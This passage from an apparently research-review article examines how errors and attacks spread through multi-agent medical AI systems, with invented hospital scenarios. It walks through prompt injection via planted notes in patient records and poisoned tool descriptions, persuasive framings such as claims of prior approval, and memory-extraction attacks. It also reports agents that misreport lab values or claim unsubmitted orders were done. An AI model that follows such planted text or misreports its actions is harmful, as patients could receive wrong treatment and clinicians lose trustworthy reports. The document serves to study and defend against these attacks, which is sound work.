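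The compounding formula predicts the opposite if nobody corrects anything. When an agent took over an answer, it corrected 35.2% of the tracked claims and made another 19.4% less wrong. It left 21.3% as false as before, made 7.3% worse, and deleted 11.4%. It "overcorrected" 3.8%, meaning it distorted or removed something true. The remaining 1.6% changed meaning in some other way.

However, part of the improvement comes from the choice of models. The paper's averages show that GPT-5.3 always went first in these chains and LLaMA always went last in the three-agent ones. LLaMA might have scored lower in any position. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six orders of the three models. Chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 averaged about 0.418 when it went first, so it does seem to have benefited from reading the other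 models' answers.

The later agents also removed some true details along with the false ones, so factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three agents. A single agent that looked up reference documents had a worse hallucination score than the three-agent chain but better factual accuracy, at about 0.80 or 0.82 depending on the table. In a hospital, leaving out a true detail can be as dangerous as adding a false one, yet the hallucination score might improve if an agent shortens a summary and drops the apixaban.

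Jamshidi and colleagues describe further runs with planted errors but report no separate results for them. Their figures therefore apply to mistakes the models made on their own. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied planted errors in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They changed a name, date, quantity or other fact in the text that agents received and measured how many final answers were still correct. They tested three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a sequence, a vote, a debate and a mesh. The questions came from HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that require facts from several documents.

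Accuracy fell by an average of about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, when only one agent received the false statement, and by 16 to 27 points when the error was in the text that all the agents shared. With one of the models, the error in the shared text cut the mesh's accuracy from 38% to 8%, while a design in which agents gave each other feedback fell only from 34% to 28%. MedSentry's decentralized team did well against one malicious member, but the mesh result suggests that having many connections can't be relied on to protect agents from a bad source.

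The loss from a single misled agent may have been small because later agents corrected the error, because they ignored that agent, or because the changed fact had no bearing on the question. Yu and colleagues measured the final answers but did not count how often each explanation applied.

REPA is a model for predicting how strongly an error will spread. It compares two runs of the same question, one with the error and one without, and scores how much each agent's input and output changed. It uses many such pairs to estimate how much of a change in an agent's input reappears in its output. Multiplying these estimates along a route gives the share of the change that reaches the end, and adding the shares from all routes gives the total.

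Suppose an ordering agent passes on 50% of a change in its input, and a pharmacy agent passes on 60% of what it receives. The pharmacist's queue would then show 30% of the original change. If a second route carried another 20%, the total would be 50%. REPA tracks four kinds of error, including factual mistakes and hallucinations, so it uses a four-by-four matrix for each agent instead of a single percentage. The matrix allows for one kind of error turning into another, such as a factual mistake in the input that leads to an irrelevant answer.

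REPA ranked the test conditions well by how strongly errors spread, with an average correlation of 0.84 between predicted and measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that ignored the steps in between. It predicted the size of the effects less reliably. On questions about photosynthesis, for example, the ranking correlation was 0.82 but the average error was 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hospital could still use such a method to find its most error-prone connection before linking agents to live orders, though nobody has shown that it works on patient records.

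The same approach can help find the source of a fault. Yu and colleagues made one agent return a placeholder instead of its work. REPA identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose output had changed most, because REPA discounted changes inherited from earlier agents. In another test, the researchers disabled one or two agents and then restored the instructions of the agent that REPA selected. Accuracy rose from about 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged system's 32%. However, a missing answer is much easier to spot than a wrong potassium level in a well-written note.

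### Whether a reviewing agent catches dangerous orders

The pharmacy agent in the invented system is meant to catch other agents' mistakes. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested models in a similar role. The experiment used MedAgentBench, a simulated EHR with data from 100 de-identified patients and 300 tasks written by physicians. Only three of the original tasks require a medication order, so Ghafouri added 15 in which an agent must order replacement magnesium or potassium for a patient whose level is low.

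Two agents each attempted all 315 tasks twice, for 1,260 runs. Ghafouri made 416 copies of 193 correct sequences of actions and inserted one clinical error into each copy. Agents had produced 137 of the correct sequences. The other 56 were scripted, including 32 of the 34 that ended in a medication order. Six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then judged whether each sequence was safe. A rule-based checker also looked for errors such as a wrong patient, a wrong dose or a missing laboratory test.

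The table gives the percentage of inserted errors each reviewer detected. The judges could see the agent's actions, the EHR's responses and the agent's reasoning.

| Inserted error | Faulty runs | Average judge | Majority of judges | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% |
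| Order contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Laboratory or other value misreported | 60 | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| Action reported as done but never submitted | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| All errors | 416 | 84% | 87% | 71% |

The judges were good at spotting a wrong patient, dose or unit, where the mistake is visible in the order itself. They did worst when an agent misreported a value that the EHR had returned correctly. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had passed a faulty run as safe. Nine of the explanations mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record.

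Detection rates mean little without false alarm rates, because a judge that flagged every order would catch every error. Judges given the full information flagged 6% of the correct runs on average, with individual models ranging from 1% to 14%. The model with the highest detection rate (96%) also raised the most false alarms.

The study reports the gap between how often judges flagged the faulty runs and how often they flagged the correct originals, but it gives no separate false-alarm rate for each type of error. For skipped laboratory checks, the judges caught 95% of the errors, but the gap was no more than 74 percentage points, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct originals. The high detection rate therefore partly reflects a tendency to flag those orders whether or not a check was missing.

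When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and couldn't tell correct runs from faulty ones. Adding the agent's actions reduced false alarms to about 40%, and adding the EHR's responses reduced them to 7%. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't improve the judges' performance overall, and it made them worse at noticing misreported values.

This suggests a change to the invented hospital system, in which the ordering agent sends the pharmacy agent its reason for each order. The pharmacy agent should itself retrieve the laboratory results from the record and ignore the explanation, at least for its first check. This would protect it against an ordering agent that misquoted the record, but not against errors in the record.

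Using more judges added little because the models tended to miss the same errors. Combining all six raised the gap between the flag rates for faulty and correct runs to about 85 points, from 81 for the best single model. Adding the rule-based checker to a majority vote of the judges helped more, raising detection from 87% to 97%. The checker and the judges missed different kinds of errors. For example, the checker missed every wrong code, while the judges caught nearly all of them.

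The 97% is probably optimistic. The checker's rules cover many of the errors Ghafouri chose to insert, and every correct run in the comparison had already passed the checker, so the study couldn't measure how often it would reject a good order. A pharmacist would want to know that rate before relying on the checker.

Medical training didn't guarantee a better reviewer. MedGemma 27B, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses. The other five judges, including the general-purpose model of the same size, Gemma 3 27B, caught all nine. Nine overdoses are too few for a precise comparison, but a hospital should test a medical model on dose errors before choosing it for the pharmacy queue.

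Real orders would also contain far fewer errors than the test set. Ghafouri calculated that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would point to a real error. At 5%, this would rise to 63%. If three out of four warnings were false, pharmacists might start to dismiss them all, including a correct one about a heparin dose.

MedAgentBench's own grader detected 91% of the inserted errors but accepted all 38 runs that skipped a required laboratory check. It also missed this problem in unmodified runs. Among 587 that it had accepted, the checker found nine in which the agent correctly placed no order but never looked up the result that would justify the decision. The agent was right by luck, and it might place or omit an order for the next patient without checking either.

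### Simulated patients and model graders

In most of these studies, language models both produced and graded the results. Yu and colleagues compared their grader with GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 pairs of answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the grader reached 0.87 for factual errors but only 0.60 for hallucinations. Small differences in Jamshidi and colleagues' hallucination scores therefore call for caution, since those scores also depend partly on a model's judgment. MedSentry's ethics scores can't be converted into a number of harmed patients.

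Ghafouri avoided much of this problem by inserting the errors, so the correct verdict was always known. But the study used fixed rules rather than clinicians to rate how harmful each error would be, and only 12 of the 416 errors were in the most dangerous category. The tasks were also short, with at most eight rounds of requests to the EHR, whereas an agent that follows a patient through a week in hospital has many more chances to lose a detail or repeat an old mistake.

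None of the five studies connects records, pharmacy and devices. The agents in MedSentry and in the simulated consultations only exchanged messages. Ghafouri's agents wrote orders, but the simulated server acknowledged each one without saving it, so a wrong dose could not reach a pharmacy agent or a pump. The results can't show how often a pharmacist, a nurse or a pump's dose limit would stop an error that a reviewing agent had missed.

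The errors in Ghafouri's study also came from a fixed list, whereas an attacker could choose the kind that reviewers are worst at catching. A majority of the judges caught every changed unit but missed 65% of misreported laboratory values.

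## Experiments with text planted in the patient record

Text planted in a patient's record can be harder to catch than a malicious agent, because every agent that opens the record reads the same false statement. The most damaging errors in Yu and colleagues' tests were also shared among agents.

### How planted text reaches the agents

Staff scan referral letters into the record, patients send messages through the portal, and software imports notes and results from other organizations. Agents also read material from outside the chart, such as retrieved treatment guidelines and tool output. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) point out in *The Model Knows Better* that progress notes contain text copied from earlier notes and other systems. A false sentence can therefore stay in the chart after someone corrects the original document.

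In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) identified who could plant text in one medical application. Someone with a staff account, a stolen account or control of a connected system could write in the free-text fields for a patient's visit. Changing the documents the application retrieves would require an insider or control of the software that loads them. A logged-in user could also alter a request on its way from the browser to the server.

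None of these experiments involved sending a letter or portal message through a hospital's normal intake process. Sakib and colleagues, for example, put planted text in every attacked case and did not study how the text would get there. The success rates are for text that an agent has already read, so a hospital that kept most planted passages out of its records would see a lower rate per attempt.

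Some planted text gives the model a command, such as a claim that its task is finished and a new one has begun. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026), a review of risks in health systems, calls such text prompt injection. Other planted text contains no instruction and reads like a clinical opinion, such as a note that specialists advise against a drug. Sakib and colleagues count both as prompt injection, because an attacker adds both to change the decision. The difference matters for defense because real charts contain many specialists' recommendations but almost no commands to a language model.

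### A false note about a newborn

One of Sakib and colleagues' examples is a newborn exposed to HIV. MDAgents, a research system in which several agents discuss a medical case, correctly recommended zidovudine, a drug that lowers the baby's risk of infection. The researchers then added one note to the record that recommended reassurance and cited expert consensus. MDAgents changed its answer to reassurance and follow-up.

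The case comes from a test on 591 MedQA exam questions. The researchers compared MDAgents with a single model and with MedAgents, in which specialist agents revise a joint report until they agree. They ran MDAgents and the single model on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and ran MedAgents only on Qwen. In each attack, they added one passage at the end of the record to support a wrong answer chosen at random. An attack succeeded if a system that had answered correctly without the passage switched to that wrong answer.

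Two of the eight attacks used commands and six used persuasion. The last two columns of the table are averages calculated from the paper's per-attack results.

| System | All eight attacks | Two commands | Six persuasive texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Qwen model | 28.7% | 42% | 24% |
| MDAgents with Qwen | 26.8% | 32% | 25% |
| MedAgents with Qwen | 21.7% | 33% | 18% |
| Single Llama model | 52.2% | 99% | 37% |
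| MDAgents with Llama | 60.9% | 98% | 48% |

MDAgents offered no protection against persuasive text. With Qwen, its small overall advantage over a single model came from one command, which succeeded in 58% of cases against MDAgents and 80% against the single model. With Llama, persuasive text succeeded more often against MDAgents than against the single model. MedAgents did somewhat better, but attacks still changed about one in five correct answers.

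The votes inside MDAgents show why the team didn't help. When the agents ran on Llama, most of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five records without an attack. With planted text, this rose to almost two thirds of records, and the wrong answer was nearly always the one the attacker wanted. The same problem arises when three agents read one false medication list and then vote on whether heparin is safe. MDAgents also gives some cases to a single agent, so no other agent can disagree.

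The most effective wording depended on the model. A made-up journal article changed 24% of MDAgents' answers with Qwen and 75% with Llama. A command to adopt a persona that ignores medical evidence worked in 7% of cases with Qwen and 97% with Llama. A hospital would therefore have to test the model it uses and repeat the tests after changing models.

### Why detectors miss a well-written note

Sakib and colleagues also tried seven existing defenses. Three change the prompt by warning the model about planted instructions, repeating the task after the record, or marking where the record begins and ends. PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel are trained detectors that flag a whole record as suspicious. PromptArmor uses a language model to find the planted text, then deletes it. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in untrusted material.

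The table shows how often attacks on MDAgents succeeded under some of these defenses and under the researchers' own method, which checks clinical opinions against the patient's findings. The second column covers the command stating that the task is finished, and the third covers the kind of note that misled MDAgents about the newborn.

| Defense | Command, Qwen | Consensus note, Qwen | All eight, Qwen | All eight, Llama |
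|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 38.3% | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the prompt | 36.9% | 30.7% | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.0% | 38.3% | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel | 15.0% | 38.3% | 18.3% | 37.0% |
| PromptArmor | 1.9% | 32.4% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Check against findings | 9.1% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 7.4% |

PromptGuard 2 stopped every command but none of the persuasive texts. When either trained detector flags a record, the system gives no answer. This prevents a wrong answer, but it could let an attacker disable the system for one patient by planting an obvious command in that patient's chart.

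The warning helped Qwen but not Llama. Meta-SecAlign was an even worse option. Attacks on MDAgents succeeded in 54.7% of cases with it, and accuracy without an attack fell from 81.4% to 61.9%.

PromptArmor was the best of the existing defenses, but it depends on the planted text looking like an instruction. Sakib and colleagues also used two other collections of medical attacks, *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) and *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), whose planted texts use persuasion instead of instructions. PromptArmor flagged none of these texts.

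### Checking opinions against the patient's findings

The researchers developed their method after finding that a model could usually reject a planted passage when checking it was the only task, even after following it while answering the medical question. When a model had followed a planted passage, they showed it the passage again and asked whether the patient's findings supported it. The model rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of these cases.

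Their defense therefore adds a separate check after the system gives its first answer. It uses a distinction from clinical notes, where doctors record what the patient reported and what staff measured separately from their own assessment and plan.

First, a small model reads the record one sentence at a time and labels each sentence as an observation or an interpretation. Symptoms, test results and past treatment count as observations. Diagnoses, recommendations and instructions count as interpretations, as does any sentence that mixes both kinds. In the newborn's case, the interpretations included the planted note and a true statement that a detectable viral load put the baby at high risk.

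A larger model then checks whether any interpretation supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the system keeps its answer, because the planted text probably didn't cause it. In the newborn's case, the false note supported reassurance, so the case went on to the next step.

The same larger model now judges each interpretation against the observations and its own medical knowledge. It doesn't see the system's answer and is instructed to disregard who supposedly made a claim, so the words "expert consensus" don't count in a claim's favor. The model accepted the statement about viral load and rejected the planted note. The software deleted the note, and MDAgents answered again from the remaining record, this time recommending zidovudine.

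On MedQA, this defense lowered the attack success rate to between 3.7% and 7.4%, depending on the system. When there was no attack, it changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. It also worked with MedGemma, the medical model that had missed several tenfold overdoses in Ghafouri's study. On a sample of 100 questions, the success rate of attacks on MDAgents with MedGemma fell from 53.7% to 6.0%. PromptGuard 2 and PromptArmor were still better at stopping the obvious command, so a hospital might use one of them as well, although the paper reports no test of the combination.

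Separating observations from interpretations provides much of the protection. When the researchers skipped that step, the system judged the planted note against evidence that included the note itself, and the consensus attack succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%. Skipping the second step gave no extra protection and made the system answer again 70% to 93% more often.

The defense also deletes some good advice. Adding a true consensus note to the MedQA records raised MDAgents' accuracy from 89% to 98%, but with the defense running, accuracy was only 93%. On the hardest questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but the defense cut that to 52%. The checking model keeps only the opinions it can confirm, so it is most likely to delete a correct opinion when that opinion depends on specialist knowledge the model lacks. Showing a doctor the doubtful sentence instead of deleting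 it would avoid that loss but add to the doctor's work.

Sakib and colleagues then tested three attacks designed with knowledge of the defense. Each targeted one of its steps, for instance by presenting a recommendation as a finding. These attacks succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases with the defense and 19% to 52% without it. In another test, the attacker was a language model that saw the system's answer and could rewrite its planted text up to five times. It succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases with the defense and 54% to 84% without it. This attacker was not told how the defense worked, so one that knew this and also saw the answers might do better. Someone who sends a referral letter will rarely see the system's answer, but a patient who can read their own chart might see its effects.

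The checks used about 8,000 tokens per record, which the researchers estimate costs about $2 per 1,000 records. But the labeling model runs once for every sentence, and the exam questions used in the experiments are short. A chart covering years of treatment would cost more to check and would give the labeling model more sentences to mislabel.

The method's main problem in the invented four-agent hospital system is that it accepts every observation as true. The labeling instructions treat medication history as an observation, so the referral letter's false claim that the patient had stopped taking apixaban would be included in the evidence. The checking model might then reject a doctor's correct warning about giving heparin too soon after apixaban, because the warning would seem to contradict the findings. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital has to check altered findings at their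 source.

### Why reported success rates differ so much

Other studies of planted medical text report success rates from below 20% to above 90%. Much of the variation comes from where the text appears, whom it seems to come from and how harmful an answer must be to count as a success.

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues report one of the highest attack success rates. They simulated 216 conversations between patients and three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Half the conversations contained an attack. Some attacks used details of the patient's case to promote red ginseng or an opioid, while others cited invented studies or guidelines favoring drugs such as thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects.

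An attack counted as successful if the model's main recommendation was unsafe. The main recommendation was unsafe in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in four of the 108 without an attack. In 69.4% of the attacked conversations, the unsafe recommendation was still present two turns later. The paper also gives a figure of 91.7% for the most dangerous scenarios, but this is based on 36 conversations, while the five scenarios listed in that category should have produced 45.

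The researchers also tested three larger models in October 2025, using only the scenario in which a pregnant patient asks about nausea. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs with the attack, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. Without the attack, none recommended it. Five runs of one scenario show that these models could fail badly, but not how often they would fail on ordinary questions.

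In all these tests, software added the planted text to the patient's own message, as a malicious browser extension might. Models are meant to follow their user's requests, so the results probably overstate the danger of similar text in a letter or a retrieved document.

MPIB supports that reading. Lee, Jang and Choi tested 13 open-weight models, most of them now old, with attacks placed in the user's question or in a retrieved document. Another model rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. Attacks in the question led to severely harmful answers, rated 3 or above, in 64% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 2% to 64% for attacks in a document. The questions and attacks differed between the two groups, so the location of the text may not explain the whole gap.

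The definition of success matters just as much. With Qwen-2.5-32B, attacks in a document led to harm rated 2 or above in 59.4% of cases but to severe harm in only 1.6%. A hospital that looked only at the first figure might overestimate the danger to patients, although a moderately harmful answer can still delay treatment.

MPIB's percentages are rough because the rating model produced an unusable result for 27% of the attacked answers, which the researchers counted as unsafe, and because each model was tested on only about 130 attacks. When Sakib and colleagues ran all 582 of MPIB's document attacks on MDAgents with the newer Qwen model, 26.5% of the answers were rated 2 or above, about half the lowest rate in the original study. Newer models may be harder to mislead, but a different model rated the answers, so the comparison isn't exact.

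The four defenses in MPIB gave mixed results. Telling the model to prioritize its original instructions over retrieved text lowered severe harm in document attacks from 7.8% to 1.6% with Qwen-2.5-72B, but raised the share of answers rated 2 or above from 57.8% to 75.0% with Llama-3.1-8B. Using a separate model to remove instructions from the documents helped some models and made others worse. In Sakib and colleagues' systems, neither defense changed the share of harmful answers by more than five percentage points, while checking against findings roughly halved it.

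Of these tests, MedMisBench includes the newest commercial models, which date from early 2026. Zhou and colleagues added one misleading sentence to each of 10,932 medical questions and ran 11 versions of several models. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and 51.5% of the answers that had been correct became wrong. That share was 36.1% for GPT-5.4, 39.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at the higher of its two tested reasoning settings.

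More reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly harder to mislead but made both Gemini models easier to mislead. The attack success rate against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 37.5% to 54.0%, even though the model answered more of the original questions correctly.

The apparent source of the sentence had a much larger effect. Claims presented as the patient's own belief changed 18.5% of correct answers, compared with 65.2% for plain statements of fact and 69.5% for text styled as a guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure. This suggests that an agent could make a false claim more persuasive by summarizing it. If a patient writes that they think they can stop apixaban, and the intake agent enters "apixaban stopped" in the medication list, the ordering agent doesn't receive the wording that might have kept it from accepting the claim. MedMisBench didn't test agents that rewrite each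 other's text, but keeping the source of every entry visible would be a simple precaution.

Contradicting evidence also helped. When the researchers supplied a true statement for the correct answer alongside false ones for all the others, only 18.7% of correct answers became wrong. In a test on very difficult questions, letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web and check its sources reduced successful attacks from 81.5% to 16.1%. The smaller Flash-Lite model still failed in 40.7% of cases. In a separate test of three models, a written warning that the added text might be false lowered the rate by only 10 to 14 percentage points.

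Some of the measured failures may come from flaws in the questions. Reviewers with clinical training examined 89 questions and judged that in 84.3% of them the original answer was clearly still correct after the sentence was added. They also found that 38.2% of 89 model responses were wrong and could cause serious harm. However, 84% of the reviewed responses were wrong, compared with 62% across the whole benchmark, so the review seems to have included a disproportionate share of failures. The 38.2% figure is therefore not a good estimate of how often a planted sentence would endanger a patient.

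### When planted text changes a report or an order

All the results so far concern answers to questions, but Kearns studied an application that acts on patient data. Its agents retrieve a synthetic patient's details, call tools and write a medical report as a PDF. For patients with suspected Covid-19, they also search for similar X-rays and use an image classifier to estimate the probability of the disease.

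In the original design, one agent had every tool and all the data. It also used the same conversation for every user, so an attacker could make it reveal another patient's report. Kearns divided the work among four agents. One chooses which agents and tools to use and never sees patient data, one retrieves the patient's details, one handles the X-rays, and one writes the report. A list specifies which tools each agent may call, and ordinary software blocks any other call. The new design assembles prompts on the server, where a user can't edit them, and starts a new conversation for every task.

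Kearns tested both designs in 500 trials, using five small commercial models and 60 attack scenarios. An attack counted as successful if the output moved in the direction the attacker intended. The redesign lowered the success rate from 31% to 10% for text planted in retrieved X-ray records and from 42% to 25% for text in the fields of a patient's visit. Editing requests in the browser worked in 59% of trials on the original design, but the redesign made such edits impossible.

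The results by goal are more informative than the averages.

| Attacker's goal | Trials per design | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through a visit field | 30 | 77% | 73% |
| Change the diagnosis through a retrieved record | 50 | 48% | 20% |
| Reveal patient data or hidden instructions | 70 | 13% | 4% |
| Trigger a tool | 25 | 28% | 0% |
| Replace the report's content | 25 | 40% | 0% |

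The redesign worked well against attacks that needed access the agents no longer had. Seven attacks revealed a patient's record in the original design, and none did in the redesign. In seven trials, an attack triggered a tool in the original design but not in the redesign. In six of these, the model was still misled into trying to call the forbidden tool, but the software blocked the call.

Attacks that change a diagnosis need no extra access, because stating a diagnosis is part of the report writer's job. They made up 32 of the 35 successful attacks against the redesign. Two scenarios, each a request for a particular Covid-19 probability written as a physician's note, worked on every model in both designs. A retrieved note about a supposedly verified radiology correction, with an invented ticket number, worked on four of the five models in the redesign.

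A detector screened the visit fields, but not retrieved records, for text resembling known attacks. It rejected two of the 20 scenarios, both blunt commands to override instructions, and let the false physician's notes through.

Planted text was less effective in a retrieved record than in a visit field. Kearns suggests this is because the X-ray agent read the retrieved records and passed only a structured result to the report writer, whereas the visit fields reached the report writer as free text. The application didn't log how each agent handled the retrieved text, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, agents that exchange fixed fields instead of paragraphs would pass on less planted text.

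The proposed remedy is to keep the language model from handling values it doesn't need to write. Ordinary software would copy the classifier's probability into the finished report, then flag any sentence that contradicted it. The same method would suit the device agent in the invented system, where software could copy the heparin rate from the signed order. Kearns has not tested the remedy, and it would not correct an order that was wrong when the doctor signed it.

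These results come from one application whose original design was unusually insecure. Kearns was the only scorer, knew which design had produced each output, and grouped the attacks by goal after seeing the results. Each scenario ran once per model. The redesign was no less accurate when there was no attack, with 86.5% of its reports meeting all the quality criteria, compared with 72.5% for the original design. But it was slower, adding 5 to 72 seconds to the median time per report, depending on the model and the type of report.

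Planted text can change orders too. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an attack that altered a tool's description, which an agent reads to learn what the tool does. The altered text included a false policy that a diagnosis was inadequate without an advanced test. A simulated clinical agent had already identified a patient's hemorrhoids with a simple examination, but it followed the policy and ordered an unnecessary colonoscopy and pelvic MRI. The diagnosis was correct, so a reviewer who checked only the diagnosis would have missed the attack. Kearns's list of permitted tools would not have prevented it, because the agent was allowed to order tests.

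Patient data can also be exposed without appearing in an answer. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) gave agents clinical tasks, such as checking for drug interactions, that they could complete with de-identified data, along with a tool that returned made-up identifying details. The study tried seven attack framings and ranked them by how many unnecessary calls to that tool they caused. An unsupported claim that someone had already approved all tool calls caused the most, more than an instruction to ignore the privacy rules. A hospital that checked only the agents' replies for patient names would miss these calls. The framings still need to be tested as text inside a letter or note, where they might be less effective.

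Experiments on orders and reports are much less developed than those on exam questions. None of the studies described here follows planted text from one agent into a saved record entry and then into a second agent's order, so the route from the referral letter to a dangerous heparin order is still a prediction from the permission graph.

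## Experiments on what agents remember

False text in a patient's record can mislead an agent only when the agent reads that part of the record. But once the text is in the agent's persistent memory, it can affect a later session in which the agent never opens the original document. Researchers have traced text from one session into storage and then into another session's answer. Their experiments used research or general-purpose agents with synthetic or de-identified data, so the results show which memory designs fail and why, but not how often a hospital's agents would fail.

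### How an agent stores and finds memories

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next, so ordinary software has to save text and put it back into the model's input later. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways agents save text. An agent can save something when explicitly asked to. It can also have standing instructions to save anything important, in which case the model judges what is important. It can summarize a long conversation when it runs out of room or the session ends. Some agents also write up a completed task as a procedure and follow it the next time. Users may not know that the agent has saved anything unless they explicitly asked it to.

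Many agents store each memory entry as a past question and the agent's solution. When a new question arrives, the software scores each stored question's similarity to it and copies the best matches, often three to five, into the model's input as examples. One common score is edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Another uses an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Neither score gives special weight to a patient's number.

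Suppose the shared memory of the four invented hospital agents contains these two entries:

- "What is the heparin rate for patient 4471?", answered with 1,650 units per hour
- "When did patient 4417 last take apixaban?", answered with "this morning"

The device agent now searches for "What is the heparin rate for patient 4417?". The entry about patient A, number 4471, ranks first because it differs from this question by only two characters. The entry about patient B, number 4417, concerns the right person but is worded quite differently. If the software retrieves only one entry, the device agent receives patient A's heparin rate in patient B's session, without the information about apixaban. Heparin doses usually depend on weight, so the rate could be far too high if patient A is much heavier than patient B. The model might detect that the patient numbers differ, but the software has presented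 the entry as an example to follow.

The hospital can prevent this by making the software discard every entry without patient B's number before it ranks the rest. Keeping a separate memory for each staff member wouldn't be enough, because the same nurse may look after both patients.

None of the experiments described here measured how often accidental carry-over happens. Three other risks have received more attention. A user can deliberately extract entries that belong to other people. An agent can combine harmless facts from several sessions and reveal something sensitive. An attacker can poison the memory so that the agent gives later users false answers.

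### Extracting other people's questions

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested memory extraction on EHRAgent, a research agent that answers clinicians' questions by writing and running code on health records. The agent ran on GPT-4o. Its memory held 200 questions based on MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified intensive care records, along with the agent's solutions. All users shared this memory, and each search retrieved the four entries closest to the query by edit distance.

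The researchers' attack, MEXTRA, requires only the ability to ask EHRAgent questions. Each attack prompt tells the agent to return the earlier questions that the search has just placed in the model's input, in a form the agent can normally produce, which for EHRAgent is the output of a program. Another language model wrote 30 variations of the prompt, because different wording makes the search retrieve different entries.

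The 30 prompts extracted 50 different questions, a quarter of the memory. The study gives an extraction efficiency of 0.42, which is 50 divided by 120, the most questions that 30 searches with four results each could have returned. But the searches overlapped and retrieved only 55 different questions, so the attacker obtained nearly everything the agent had retrieved. Twenty-five prompts returned all four of their retrieved questions, and the other five returned none. When the researchers left the part about the output format out of the prompts, the total fell to 36 questions.

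The stored questions can themselves be sensitive. A doctor's question about a patient's HIV drug reveals that the patient takes one. The researchers counted only questions, but they point out that an attacker who has a question can easily reproduce the answer by asking it again. In a hospital, the EHR might block the request if the attacker had no right to open that patient's chart, but the attacker would still know what the question had revealed.

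The number of stored questions the attack extracted depended heavily on how EHRAgent searched its memory. With 200 questions stored, the attack extracted 50 when EHRAgent used edit distance, 20 with one embedding model and 27 with another. It also extracted fewer when EHRAgent retrieved fewer entries per search. The attack generally extracted more questions from larger memories, but a smaller share of those stored. With edit distance, it extracted 31 of 50 stored questions and 59 of 500.

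The most direct defense is to separate the memory by user, so that a search returns only that user's own questions. The researchers suggest separating users and sessions but did not test this. Separating the memory by patient would limit an attacker to questions about patients whose memory they were allowed to search. A hospital would probably need both, since colleagues who treat the same patient may not all need to know what the others asked.

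### Facts that are sensitive only in combination

A user can reveal something sensitive without stating it. For example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and the code of the program they booked in another. In a third session, the agent reads a directory that lists the code as a counseling program at a particular clinic. An agent that remembers all three details can work out who is attending counseling, where and when.

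*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 synthetic cases of this kind. In each case, the full history links a person to a sensitive service, a place and a date, but no single session does. The agent then gets an ordinary task that doesn't require the sensitive information, such as writing a message about a changed payment date, along with instructions not to volunteer private facts.

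The researchers tested six memory systems with the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and ran each case three times. They counted a case as disclosed if at least two of the three answers stated the complete link. The agent disclosed the link in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. The rate was 22.9% when the agent received the full history and zero when it received none.

Retrieval therefore kept the agent from combining some clues, but not reliably. With a memory system called A-Mem, the agent disclosed information in 40 cases, including 15 where it had not done so when it saw the full history. Some of those 15 could be due to chance, though reorganized notes may also make a connection easier to see than the original conversations do.

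The table compares five defenses on two of the memory systems. It shows the percentage of cases disclosed and the percentage of tasks completed.

| Defense | A-Mem, disclosed | A-Mem, completed | MemGPT, disclosed | MemGPT, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% | 11.1% | 18.1% |
| Stricter privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% | 5.9% | 20.9% |
| Mask personal details | 0.0% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
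| Remove names and codes shared between entries | 5.6% | 19.2% | 1.4% | 20.6% |
| Retrieve only one entry | 0.0% | 13.2% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| Filter the answer | 0.0% | 27.8% | 0.3% | 28.1% |

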